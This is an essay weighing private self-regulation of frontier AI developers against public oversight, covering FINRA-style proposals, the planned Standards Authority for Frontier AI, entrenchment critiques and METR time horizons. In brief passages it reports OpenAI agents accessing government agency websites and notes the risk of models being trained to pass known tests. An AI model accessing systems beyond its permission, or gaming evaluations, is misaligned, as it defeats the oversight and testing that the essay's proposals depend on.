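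Competition among private regulatory bodies lets developers choose the most lenient one. The plan tries to prevent this with a collective penalty. If one member has a safety lapse, the whole body can lose its certification, and then every member loses its legal protection. Developers therefore have reason to avoid bodies with careless members. Thomas objects that the plan also allows specialized bodies with few members, where this pressure would be weak. Setting a minimum number of members would help, but he thinks this would nearly turn each body into an SRO.

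The value of legal protection as a reward also depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. Thomas argues that they already discount their liability for a catastrophe because the damages would exceed what they could pay. If he is right, legal protection is a weak incentive to guard against the disasters that a frontier regulator is meant to prevent. It might work better for smaller, more frequent harms.

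Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a related idea called independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check AI companies against a standard. SB 813, a California bill pending when Thomas wrote in April, would create a state commission to set the standards and license the verifiers. Companies that passed could receive liability benefits. Thomas criticizes the bill for leaving participation voluntary and for giving developers no direct role in writing the standards, since the commission would then lack their knowledge. But excluding developers also removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

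The political economist Andrew Hall suggests that consumer-protection law could back up private rules. Federal law already forbids deceptive business practices, so the government could sue a company that advertises its compliance with a safety code and then ignores the code. This approach needs no new regulator, but it enforces only the promises that companies choose to make, and a company can keep a weak promise without deceiving anyone.

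The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, focuses on funding. Its three contributors, two of them former senior federal AI officials, compare company-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has a majority of outside directors to guard against this conflict of interest, but those directors' own interests can shift over time.

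The contributors would separate three jobs from the start: defining what counts as safe, building the testing equipment, and carrying out the evaluations. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the definitions. AI companies could pay for shared equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body. A private regulator could then use the industry's money without giving the industry control over the standard. The contributors consider a FINRA-like body under the SEC a potentially reasonable answer to the coordination problem, so they object more to the details than to the form.

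### A standard-setter without a supervisor

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, rejects the federal supervisor altogether. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, and the president could fire an AI regulator at will. President Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis took the post as a warning that any AI agency would end up under the president's control.

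He notes that companies already have many of the review processes needed. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the company once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But he argues that no one independent checks that the labs carry out such reviews. California had registered inspectors the week before he wrote, but they had no written standard to inspect against. He proposes writing a standard for frontier labs and having auditors verify that each lab has met it.

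The model for a lasting private regulator is international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write common standards, and they ran it themselves for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

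Gadinis overstates his case when he adds that the EU's AI Act copied the companies' system "almost intact", since much of the Act's treatment of high-risk systems follows the EU's older product-safety laws. Public authorities also play a larger part in his history than in his argument. The accountants' club reformed because the SEC could withhold recognition, and the standards became compulsory because governments adopted them. An AI standards board would need similar pressure, and if that came from the SEC, it would come from an agency that, by his own account, now answers to the president.

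| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who can overrule them | Why a company would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA today | FINRA, under a board with an outside majority | The SEC, then federal courts | The law requires it |
| Thomas's supervised SRO | Member companies and independent directors | A new federal agency, then courts | The law would require it |
| Ball's competing bodies | Each private body | Government, which can withdraw a body's certification | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse |
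| Verifiers under SB 813 | A state commission | The legislature and the courts | Liability benefits |
| Gadinis's standards board | Full-time members without company ties | Nobody directly, though public regulators could veto appointments | Credibility with outsiders, and possibly later legal requirements |

### Three chief executives and Washington

The heads of three leading developers each published a plan: Amodei on 10 June, Altman on 1 July and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 14 July. All three wanted outside testing of frontier models and a leading role for the United States. They differed on whether government should be the sole final referee, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted.

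Amodei's aviation-style plan would give Washington the most power. The testers might be private, but the regulator would be a federal agency that could block a model's release from the first day. The Decoder noted that the agency could also pull a model.

In the Financial Times, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would set accepted standards and assess AI's capabilities and risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Axios compared the forum to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries and companies that broke the rules would lose access to frontier models and markets.

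OpenAI had published a separate plan for the United States a month earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would write the main state AI laws into federal law, stop states from adding their own, and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. So in early summer OpenAI also wanted a public body at the center of the system.

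Only Hassabis proposed a FINRA for AI. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he described a standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above set thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published it openly. Models below the thresholds, including those from startups and universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the reviews had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass one before its developer could offer it in the US market.

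Hassabis expected the body to consult the labs about its early tests. Later it would build its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. He also suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough.

The plan pleased people who usually disagree about regulation. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters, and reports that both Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser and a frequent opponent of tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Some of them may simply have liked that it started out voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting that way but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Hassabis had made the change conditional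 on the tests proving effective and robust, but he set no date and did not say who would decide when the tests had met that condition.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis wanted to launch his AI standards body by the end of the year. He had already discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Kahn's account of that report, the new body would sit under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory organizations. Gadinis wrote in September that the Treasury's version would answer to a Treasury official.

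The government plan then stalled. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Officials had drafted an executive order for a body that government and industry would run together, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan adds that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

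Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already in talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

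Its planned work, as 李 describes it, has four parts:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a developer releases a model;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

This is more ambitious than the Frontier Model Forum's work, because auditors would have common qualifications and developers a common standard to meet. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted the Authority to add its own tests. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the testing.

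金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who left his post as a White House AI adviser in June, about becoming the Authority's chief executive. They had also discussed other possible leaders, including Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, though 李 notes that they had not contacted everyone on their list. A well-connected leader from either party might help the Authority win official recognition later.

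The founders have not explained what would happen to a company that failed a test or ignored a rule, and Stan reports that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, the Authority could probably publish a failure, refuse to certify an auditor or expel a member. Those penalties could hurt if large customers or insurers insisted on the Authority's approval, but otherwise they would be far weaker than FINRA's. The Authority would also lack the protection from competition law that a statute can give a supervised body.

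The companies also had not worked out who could join the Authority or on what terms. The first round was expected to leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though the standards might cover their models later if they became capable enough. Without Meta, at least one serious competitor would remain free to release early. Because the Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, its founders would also be deciding when their rivals came under the rules. Some people in the industry already feared that the Authority would create a new barrier to entry.

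The Authority seems to lack a public supervisor because of politics more than principle. Hassabis asked for federal oversight in July, and all three companies first sought a joint arrangement with government. The White House told them to agree among themselves first, which suggests a stopgap. But the reported plan sets no date or event for bringing in a public authority, and it names no agency to take over. If the political obstacles remain, the Authority could become permanent without anyone having argued that an unsupervised body is best.

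Events since September have left both routes open. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says the Joint Commitment of 29 September charts a path toward a self-regulation standard and is in many ways a positive step. But in November, California unveiled proposals for independent monitors inside AI labs and for emergency shutdowns, and Representative Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal rules for AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Either the California proposals or the Act could supply the public backstop that the Authority lacks. The three companies had announced no launch by early December.

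### Can an agency supervise people who know more than it does?

A supervised SRO is worth having only if the supervisor can tell a good rule from a bad one. The case for letting developers write the rules is that agencies know too little to write them. But an agency that knows so little might approve whatever the developers sent it, and its approval would make weak rules look official.

Thomas's biological-risk test shows the difficulty. Suppose the companies propose a score above which a model needs extra checks. The agency has to judge whether that score is too high. If it cannot run the test itself and does not know how much more a model can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it, it has to rely on the companies' judgment.

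AI may also be harder to supervise than stockbroking. The Council on Foreign Relations contributors say there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Once models reach top scores on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. A certificate can also go out of date when the system changes. Evaluators now get access to models at each company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Most people who can evaluate models work at private companies.

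Thomas answers that an SRO can reduce the gap. It can borrow researchers from the labs and pay market salaries from industry fees, which a government agency cannot do. Because the SRO would have only about a dozen members, its supervisor could watch each one closely, whereas SEC commissioners struggle to follow the many rule changes that different bodies send them. These are real advantages, but most of them put the experts inside the private body, while the objection is about the agency.

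A better reply is that the agency needs less knowledge to judge a rule than to write one. It can demand the companies' evidence, publish the proposal and invite criticism. Outside researchers found the loopholes in OpenAI's perplexity proposal within two weeks. A rival developer can be an even better critic, because it knows the technology and has an incentive to expose loopholes that help a competitor.

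But rivals will keep quiet about a rule that is too easy on all of them. An AI SRO is probably most likely to fail this way, because every member would gain from faster approval. Outside critics may not be able to help if the evidence is secret. The Council on Foreign Relations contributors point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security asset, while tests of a model's skill at hacking or weapons design soon would. The agency would have to judge some of the most important rules with few outsiders able to advise it.

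It would therefore need some ability of its own, although much less than a full regulator would need. A law could guarantee it access to models and enough staff to commission an independent test when a rule looked weak. Thomas partly concedes this when he criticizes a different proposal, in which government sets safety outcomes and licenses private auditors to check them. He argues that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether the auditors' results were valid. He prefers process requirements, which are easier to verify. But a company can follow a testing procedure that would not have caught the danger.

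Gadinis's plan requires less of public officials, who would only have to judge whether a nominee to the standards board was competent and independent. Finding such nominees could be hard. The Standards Authority's working group discussed possible scientific advisers including Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the field extremely well, but both already help evaluate or govern a company that the Authority would cover.

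Better-informed officials would make little difference to the Standards Authority as now planned. They could criticize a rule that was too easy on all three founders, but they would have no power to reject it.

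## The case against: private coordination entrenches the developers

A private regulator could write strict rules and still leave its founders with an advantage over everyone else. Critics of private coordination call this entrenchment, meaning that an arrangement makes its founders' power harder to remove or compete with. Entrenchment is related to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets a public authority to serve its interests, but it can happen without a public authority.

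In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies welcome strict rules, such as licensing requirements, because the rules keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few companies. The case for letting developers coordinate also starts from the first two conditions, so the conditions that make private coordination useful also make it easy to abuse.

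Critics describe five ways that private coordination entrenches the developers, and a remedy for one may not address the others. Exempting startups from fees, for example, would not make an evaluator independent of the lab that hosts it.

### Founders define what counts as safe

Aidan Gomez's company, Cohere, builds AI systems for banks, telecommunications networks and defense ministries, and has no part in the planned Standards Authority. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Gomez called the large labs' plan "a cartel by any other name" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He asked whether a handful of market-dominant companies should write safety standards for the world while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

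If the founders write a standard around their existing tests, they comply on the first day and everyone else has to rebuild their procedures. In Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a former congressional staffer suggests that large companies may want to turn their current practices into regulation so that they can avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Karpf accuses Anthropic of this because Amodei wants government to require the whole industry to do the kinds of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

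In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI evaluations appeal to policymakers because they seem like neutral measurements, although AI developers play a key part in designing and marketing them. OpenAI and Anthropic's disagreement over perplexity shows how much can depend on the choice of test.

Gomez competes with the labs he criticizes, and Wei and colleagues warn that companies sometimes make seemingly self-serving accusations of capture. Gomez also hasn't always objected to voluntary rules. Cohere signed the White House pledges in 2023 (Axios, 2023). But those pledges let each company decide how to carry them out, so signing them did not mean accepting a rival's definition of safety.

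The best reply is that few people outside the labs can yet write a good test. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that CAISI, the government's testing office, lacked technical experts in 2026, and that officials hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. Other employees were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model. Kahn reported in July that the next director had resigned after about three months.

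This is a good reason to let developers propose tests, but a weaker reason to let them approve those tests. The independent board members in Hassabis's plan would help only if they had enough votes to reject a standard the big labs want.

### Fixed costs weigh more on small rivals

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. A developer has to hire specialists, run tests, write reports and pay auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

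Suppose a compliance program costs $20 million a year. These figures are invented:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | $100 million |
| Compliance program | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 20% |
| Profit before compliance, at a 15% margin | $6 billion | $15 million |
| Profit after compliance | $5.98 billion | A loss of $5 million |

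The small developer's burden is 400 times as heavy relative to its revenue. The program would hardly affect the large developer but would turn the small one's profit into a loss. So a large developer can support the rule for good reasons, pay its full share and still gain from it.

This is Stigler's mechanism, and it does not depend on who writes the rule. Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs, said in September that the EU's AI Act could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). Defenders of safeguards often answer that the costs are modest. *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (Geo News, 2026) included the assurance that safeguards would not dramatically hinder the industry. But they could dramatically hinder smaller companies without doing so to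 the industry as a whole, because the large companies account for most of the revenue.

Regulators can lighten the burden on small companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends requirements that rise with a model's capability, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials) for startups, free open-source compliance tools, and grants for academic and non-profit developers. Hassabis would exempt any model that scores below his thresholds.

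An economist at a US think tank gave Wei and colleagues a more basic objection. The idea that companies use rules to keep newcomers out "just simply doesn't apply", the economist said, when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The $20 million program in the invented example would add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion run, too little to keep out a developer that can afford the training.

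This reply works only while frontier capability remains expensive. Ansari argues that a model trained with a hundredth of the computation can sometimes match a larger one by making repeated attempts. If the cost of training fell in proportion, the $1 billion run would cost $10 million, and compliance would cost twice that. A threshold based on training compute would exempt such a model, but Hassabis's threshold, based on benchmark scores, would not. His threshold is better for safety, because a model can be dangerous even if it was cheap to train, but it is also more likely to burden a small newcomer just as the company starts to compete.

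### Members decide who gets access

Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its unreleased Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Madhavi Singh called these companies the "AI Avengers" in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In her view, they were guarding the world, without government oversight, from a danger the AI industry had created.

Singh argues that membership gives a company a head start. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser, while rival browser makers cannot. If Anthropic later releases the model to everyone, attackers will find more flaws in the rivals' products than in Google's. The same applies to security companies, since CrowdStrike was a member and many smaller firms were not. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also absent, presumably because they did not count as operators of "critical internet infrastructure", but Singh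 could not find out how that label was decided. She also worries that the members' shared best practices could become standards that outsiders must meet but had no part in writing.

Gomez finds a precedent in Europe's car industry. By his account, manufacturers won a sweeping exemption from competition rules in 1985 by arguing that cars had become so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers needed to control who was qualified to sell and service them.

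A program like Glasswing, however, is meant to exclude some companies for a time, because a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software helps attackers as much as defenders. Singh doubts some warnings about dangerous models, because OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous and the large-scale harms never came. The comparison is weak because GPT-2 only wrote passable text, while Mythos, by Singh's own account, found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

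Someone still has to decide who goes without access, and it need not be the developer. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities with consequences for national security. But it also reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos any further, despite having no specific authority to block a deployment. The White House seems to have feared that the model would reach the wrong people, and it also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. Public control in this case kept access narrow, partly to protect the government's own supply.

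Singh proposes using a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed collaboration. The department could examine how long the exclusive access will last, what members may use the model for and whether the security reasons justify the restriction. It issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to medical suppliers that wanted to work together. Anthropic would still choose its partners, but it would have to explain the choice to the department, which has the power to sue.

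### Evaluators depend on the companies they check

Karpf objects to embedded evaluators mainly because of how they would be paid. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and competitors have offered top engineers eight- or nine-figure packages. Evaluators need much the same skills as the employees they work beside. If they earn similar salaries, he argues, the money will come from the same funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, or $80,000 at entry level, they will eventually apply for a job at the company they are checking. He expects evaluators to become either a "revolving door to the industry" or hopelessly outmatched.

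Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the energy company's accounts while also earning consulting fees from it. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts for years, and Andersen collapsed soon afterward. Karpf concludes that industry captures independent monitors when government does not enforce the rules, particularly when a lot of money is involved.

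US securities law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, but this was not enough because Enron chose and paid its auditor. Requiring AI developers to use evaluators would likewise leave much of Karpf's worry in place unless someone other than the developers selected the evaluators and controlled their pay.

Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not meaningfully independent, with no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". An evaluator in that position can still do useful work, and METR told readers how much evidence Anthropic had redacted from its assessment. But before each criticism, it has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

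Several proposals are meant to break this dependence. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's policy framework includes assigning assessors at random. This would prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor with the next contract. Under Google's plan, which is closer to ordinary accounting, established audit firms would visit once a year and would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process.

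The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would license verification organizations outside the labs. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argued that this would create a market for independent verification and make verification a profession of its own. Evaluators with many possible clients would have less to fear from losing one.

Licensing has failed before, though, as Gomez's account of the credit-rating agencies shows. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules and gave three agencies official status. It never published criteria for how another firm could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies, which the bond issuers paid, gave top ratings to securities built on risky mortgages before the 2008 crisis. Gomez uses this history to argue against the large AI labs, but it was the SEC that created the barrier to entry. A licensing law for AI evaluators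 would need open criteria for new entrants and a source of money other than the companies being evaluated.

### A working private scheme lowers the pressure for law

Legislators have limited time, and they may turn to other issues if an industry seems to have its problems under control. On this view, a private scheme does harm by succeeding, because each year without a disaster makes a law look less necessary. Political scientists have tested this idea in experiments outside AI.

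Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, sees this entrenchment in the Joint Commitment of 29 September. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC. The White House responded with the commitment, a "morally binding" document that recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Görgen concludes that self-regulation, until then a bet by the companies, "has become state policy".

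Private schemes can also shape later laws. An executive at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that announcements like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House pledges essentially set the agenda for regulation. Lawmakers who need a starting text tend to use one that already exists. Wei and colleagues add that this influence is not always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

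Pressure for legislation has persisted so far. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for it in an NBC interview that aired on 27 September, saying "No one thinks self-regulation is enough" (Reuters, *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*, 2026). He wanted compulsory safeguards and monitoring that politicians and law enforcement would help design. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. Altman told the UN Security Council a day later that national and international standards were needed.

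Clegg made a more political version of the argument at a conference in Amsterdam on 24 September. He said the labs could not go on marking their "own homework for the next 10, 20 years". He described an "almost pitchfork rebellion" against AI in the United States, most visible in canceled data centers, and expected it to get worse without baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody. He did not think the standards had to include tests before release.

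Someone can reject self-regulation without admiring existing AI law or believing that AI threatens a catastrophe. Clegg called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner", and a month later he dismissed tech leaders' warnings about AI as "apocalyptic hyperbole", according to Lester (2026), in *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*. His objection is that generative AI helps each individual who uses it but takes so much capital that it concentrates power in a small number of people.

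These statements show only that private coordination has not silenced demands for law so far. Reuters traced the surge of support for federal intervention to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July, so people were calling for law just after companies' own controls had visibly failed. If the mechanism is real, the calls will fade after a quiet year or two, but nobody has yet had a chance to observe whether they do.

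### What the research on capture is based on

Wei and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of how AI companies influence US policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interview sessions of 40 to 60 minutes with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of the experts were in the United States, with a few from Britain and the EU, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The study defined capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest, so influence alone does not qualify.

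The lead author showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most also worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of what Stigler's model predicts.

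Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One, the think-tank economist, cited the cost of training. The other said that developers were not trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Karpf wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public.

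These are informed opinions from people who watched the policy process, and many of the channels they describe leave few public records. But a table of suggested answers may have affected which channels they mentioned, and nobody inside the companies was interviewed about motives. The interviews also took place more than two years before anyone reported plans for a Standards Authority.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were attempts to control the narrative, such as claims that "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contentious readings of existing law. These are tactics that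 journalists reported, so the count doesn't measure how often a tactic changed a rule. Articles about conflicts over regulation will also naturally contain many examples of lobbying.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach traced how their accounts of AI's past and future supported particular forms of governance. The study is good evidence of whom senators heard from, but it is unknown what they would have done after hearing from other people.

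Together, the studies make it very plausible that industry influences public policy. None of them measures whether a private safety body raises barriers to competitors, and most of the influence they record pushes toward less regulation. They therefore give more support to the worry that private coordination weakens pressure for legislation than to the worry that its fixed costs hold back competitors.

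A public regulator would have problems of its own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI agency would face pressure from AI companies and from groups that AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adds that the regulator itself can be the threat. US policy changed sharply when a new administration revoked the previous executive order on AI and turned the government's safety institute into CAISI, so no one can assume that a government's goals will match those of safety. This is the best general reply to the critics, because entrenchment counts against private coordination only to the extent that public regulation would entrench the developers less. An unsupervised private body, such as a trade association, still has the disadvantage that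 voters cannot replace its board, as they can replace the government that appoints a captured regulator.

### Entrenchment by intent and by effect

Gomez describes the labs as wolves in sheep's clothing that use fear to win control over their competitors. The Trump administration has made a similar accusation of "moat-digging". Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but still expects his plans to favor Anthropic. Gomez accuses the labs of coordinating in order to keep others out, whereas Karpf's argument requires only that coordination have that effect, whatever the labs intend.

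Pielemeier and colleagues provide some evidence about intent. They compared the main policy statements of five companies, and the results look little like the program of a cartel:

| Company | Control over releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a dangerous model | Includes random assignment of assessors |
| OpenAI | CAISI would be the central testing body, with no position on whether it could stop a release | Every state law should require independent audits |
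| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits by established firms |
| Microsoft (2023 plan) | A new regulator would license models and the data centers that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing |
| Meta | No review before release, but labs would give the government partly trained models and technical staff | None mentioned |

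Anthropic is asking for an agency that could stop its own models, while Meta says that delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. If the companies had agreed on how to exclude their rivals, their positions would probably be closer than this. But Microsoft's 2023 proposal closely resembles Stigler's textbook example of a licensing requirement.

Other evidence counts against a shared plan to exclude competitors. The three founders of the Standards Authority first sought a body with federal oversight. In July, AI's biggest companies other than Anthropic signed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on. Cohere signed it too, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). Such models let small companies compete without paying for a huge training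 run, so it would be odd for companies planning to exclude competitors to sign the letter, although signing is easy.

Three years of pledges and information sharing had evidently not closed the frontier to other companies by 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost equaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic much sooner than many people had expected, and Meta also joined the leaders that year. But those arrangements had little power over anyone, so they are a poor guide to how a body that sets standards and certifies auditors would affect competition. Kahn notes that many people suspected Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models. If that is how newcomers catch up, agreements that restrict access to the best models would slow them down, even if the agreements were meant only for security.

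Developers could weaken the case against them by accepting rules that cost them more, relative to their size, than they cost their rivals. Size matters because a large company can spend heavily on a rule and still gain from it. In the invented example, replacing the $20 million program with a levy of 0.05% of revenue would still cost the large developer $20 million but would cost the small one only $50,000, which would remove the large developer's advantage. A duty that applied only to the few most capable models would put the large developer at a disadvantage.

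Some conduct already counts against the critics' case. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators before its rivals had to, and OpenAI published scores that could help its competitors. But both companies acted voluntarily and could change course. It would be much stronger evidence if the founders adopted a binding rule they could not later withdraw from, or if the Standards Authority failed a founder's model or admitted Meta and Cohere on published terms. The FRONTIER Act offers a more immediate test, because the critics predict that the founders will cite the Authority as a reason to reject the bill. If the founders instead support licensed verifiers they do not control, the critics will have to explain why.

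## How the gap between AI capability and AI rules has changed since 2023

The arguments for and against private coordination both depend on how far the law lags behind the technology. If the lag is a few months, companies can use temporary agreements until the rules catch up. If the lag keeps growing, they will probably keep renewing those agreements.

People describe this gap far more often than they measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI systems that improve from month to month with major laws that take years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected that in the next decade AI would outpace governments' capacity to regulate it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about robots, suggests more exact indicators, such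 as the delay in reporting a problem, the time an institution takes to respond, and how much of the field the rules cover. How much frontier models improve while an institution is responding also matters.

### Measuring capability with time horizons

The best-known measure of that improvement is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs a model on each task six times, then fits a curve of this form to the results:

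P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, P is the model's chance of success, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon *h* is the value of *t* at which P is exactly 1/2.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. AI agents usually work several times faster on the tasks they can complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

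METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from January, re-measured 14 models on one set of 228 tasks. These four give the outline:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
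| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The horizon grew about ninetyfold in 32 months. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later figures differ somewhat, but they show the same general trend.

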